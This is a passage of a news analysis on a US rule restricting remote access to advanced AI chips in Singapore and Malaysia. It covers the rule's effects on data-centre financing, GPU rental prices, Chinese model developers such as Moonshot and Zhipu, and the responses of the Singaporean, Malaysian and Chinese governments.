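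Banks have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's plan to supply ByteDance, according to two people cited in The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. ByteDance might also leave the deal. The rule is the main cause, since the planned cluster is far above the threshold and the chips would need a license to enter Malaysia. But the banks acted before BIS had refused anything.

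Lenders are cautious because they expect the customer's rent to repay the loan and take the servers as security. If ByteDance can't lawfully use the servers, the rent may stop. The bank could then try to sell them to another Malaysian company, but the new rule also requires a license for many such transfers. Dechert warns lenders about both the loss of revenue and the effect on their collateral's value.

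Rental prices have moved much less than this might suggest. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data center companies, put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asian operators with Chinese customers were seeking US buyers for excess capacity. Jain declined to name the companies, The Business Times reports.

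A 7% fall is consistent with that explanation, but Jain said prices had already been falling during October, before the scandal became public, so the rule could have caused only part of the decline. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for AI computing, so it stands to gain commercially from attention to price swings. The November price was still 58% above the $4.55 it reported a year earlier, which suggests that operators who lose Chinese customers should be able to find others, if the new customers will accept machines in Asia.

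### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not make up for the loss, and estimated that Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

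This is a worst-case estimate. Moonshot could still rent below the threshold, use chips in the United States or find an operator that gets a license. But it has already given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. At the November B300 price, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year, more than ten times the new threshold. Moonshot declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the rule was the reason.

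Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told Reuters that the computing restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that better safeguards against "distillation" were also partly to blame for the delay. Distillation means training a model on a more capable model's answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to stop Chinese developers from doing this with their models.

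According to Chan, losing access to American models' answers mostly affects later training and smaller updates, while losing rented chips affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, the rule's main effect will appear in 2027, and a model that was late in November 2026 is weak evidence of that effect.

### AWS, Microsoft and Google

None of the three US cloud companies appears to have said publicly what it has told Chinese customers. They may have contacted customers privately, may have few Chinese rentals above the threshold in foreign data centers, or may be waiting for licenses.

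American data centre operators are also likely to gain from the rule because they can bring in chips without the country license that local competitors need. Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore told The Business Times that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules" (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*).

Singtel, Singapore's telecoms company, expects to need clearance and licenses for its AI computing service, although the business has no apparent Chinese connection. The service is only for Singapore, and its customers are mostly in the public sector and research. It has 4 megawatts of equipment installed and another 2 to come. Singtel says the impact is likely to be minimal.

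In Malaysia, analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for data centres to stay strong but to favour American customers and operators without links to China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that the builders Kenanga follows work mostly for Google, AWS and Microsoft. For these builders, the rule may change who rents the data centres more than how many they build.

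### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that the country does not enforce other governments' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. He offered to help American officials inspect chips there. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other destinations.

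Wong said the government knew exactly how chips were deployed in Singapore's own data centers. That is reassuring about smuggling from those data centers, but less so about who uses the chips remotely, and not at all about machines that a Singapore company runs in Malaysia. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, but still put the company on the Entity List seventeen months later.

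Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, spoke to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler on the day of Wong's interview. The two governments agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, and BIS plans to brief companies on the rule, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. They have not announced an exemption for Singapore.

### Malaysia plans to count chips and power

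Malaysia told its data center operators to comply with the American rule while asking Washington to explain it. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. After BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry directed that operators not host or serve any of them.

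Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, at about RM60 billion, compared with around RM38 billion from China. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to cooperate with Washington, but also a reason not to drive Chinese companies away.

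The government also plans to make operators disclose how many US-controlled GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that they would have to identify their locations and large cloud customers. A data center bill is due in parliament in 2027, so it will probably come too late to help operators meet the February licensing deadline.

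Comparing chip imports with power use could expose an operator that claims to run thousands of chips in a warehouse that draws almost no electricity. Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret. If an operator imports 10,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, the chips alone would draw 7 megawatts at full power. A reading of 5 megawatts could mean that nearly 3,000 chips are missing, or that all of them are running at about 71% of their rated power. Inspectors would have to count the chips to find out.

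Power records would help even less with remote access. If every chip is in Johor training a model for a Beijing developer, the import and electricity figures will match. To find that customer, Malaysia would need to know who rents from the operator and whom the work is for, and the planned disclosure of large cloud customers may not show whom the work is for.

### Beijing threatens countermeasures

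China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. Its commerce ministry said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and departed from an understanding between the Chinese and US leaders. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, from the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as promising countermeasures if Washington persists.

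The complaint about interference has some merit, because the rule requires a Malaysian operator to get American permission before serving a Chinese customer with machines it already owns. But Beijing has also restricted the chip trade when it suited its industrial policy, including purchases of H200s that the United States had allowed.

The commerce ministry specified no countermeasures. Rare earths are an obvious possibility, since China suspended export restrictions on them as part of the truce under which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. That suspension runs through 10 January 2027, five weeks before existing data centers must have their licenses.
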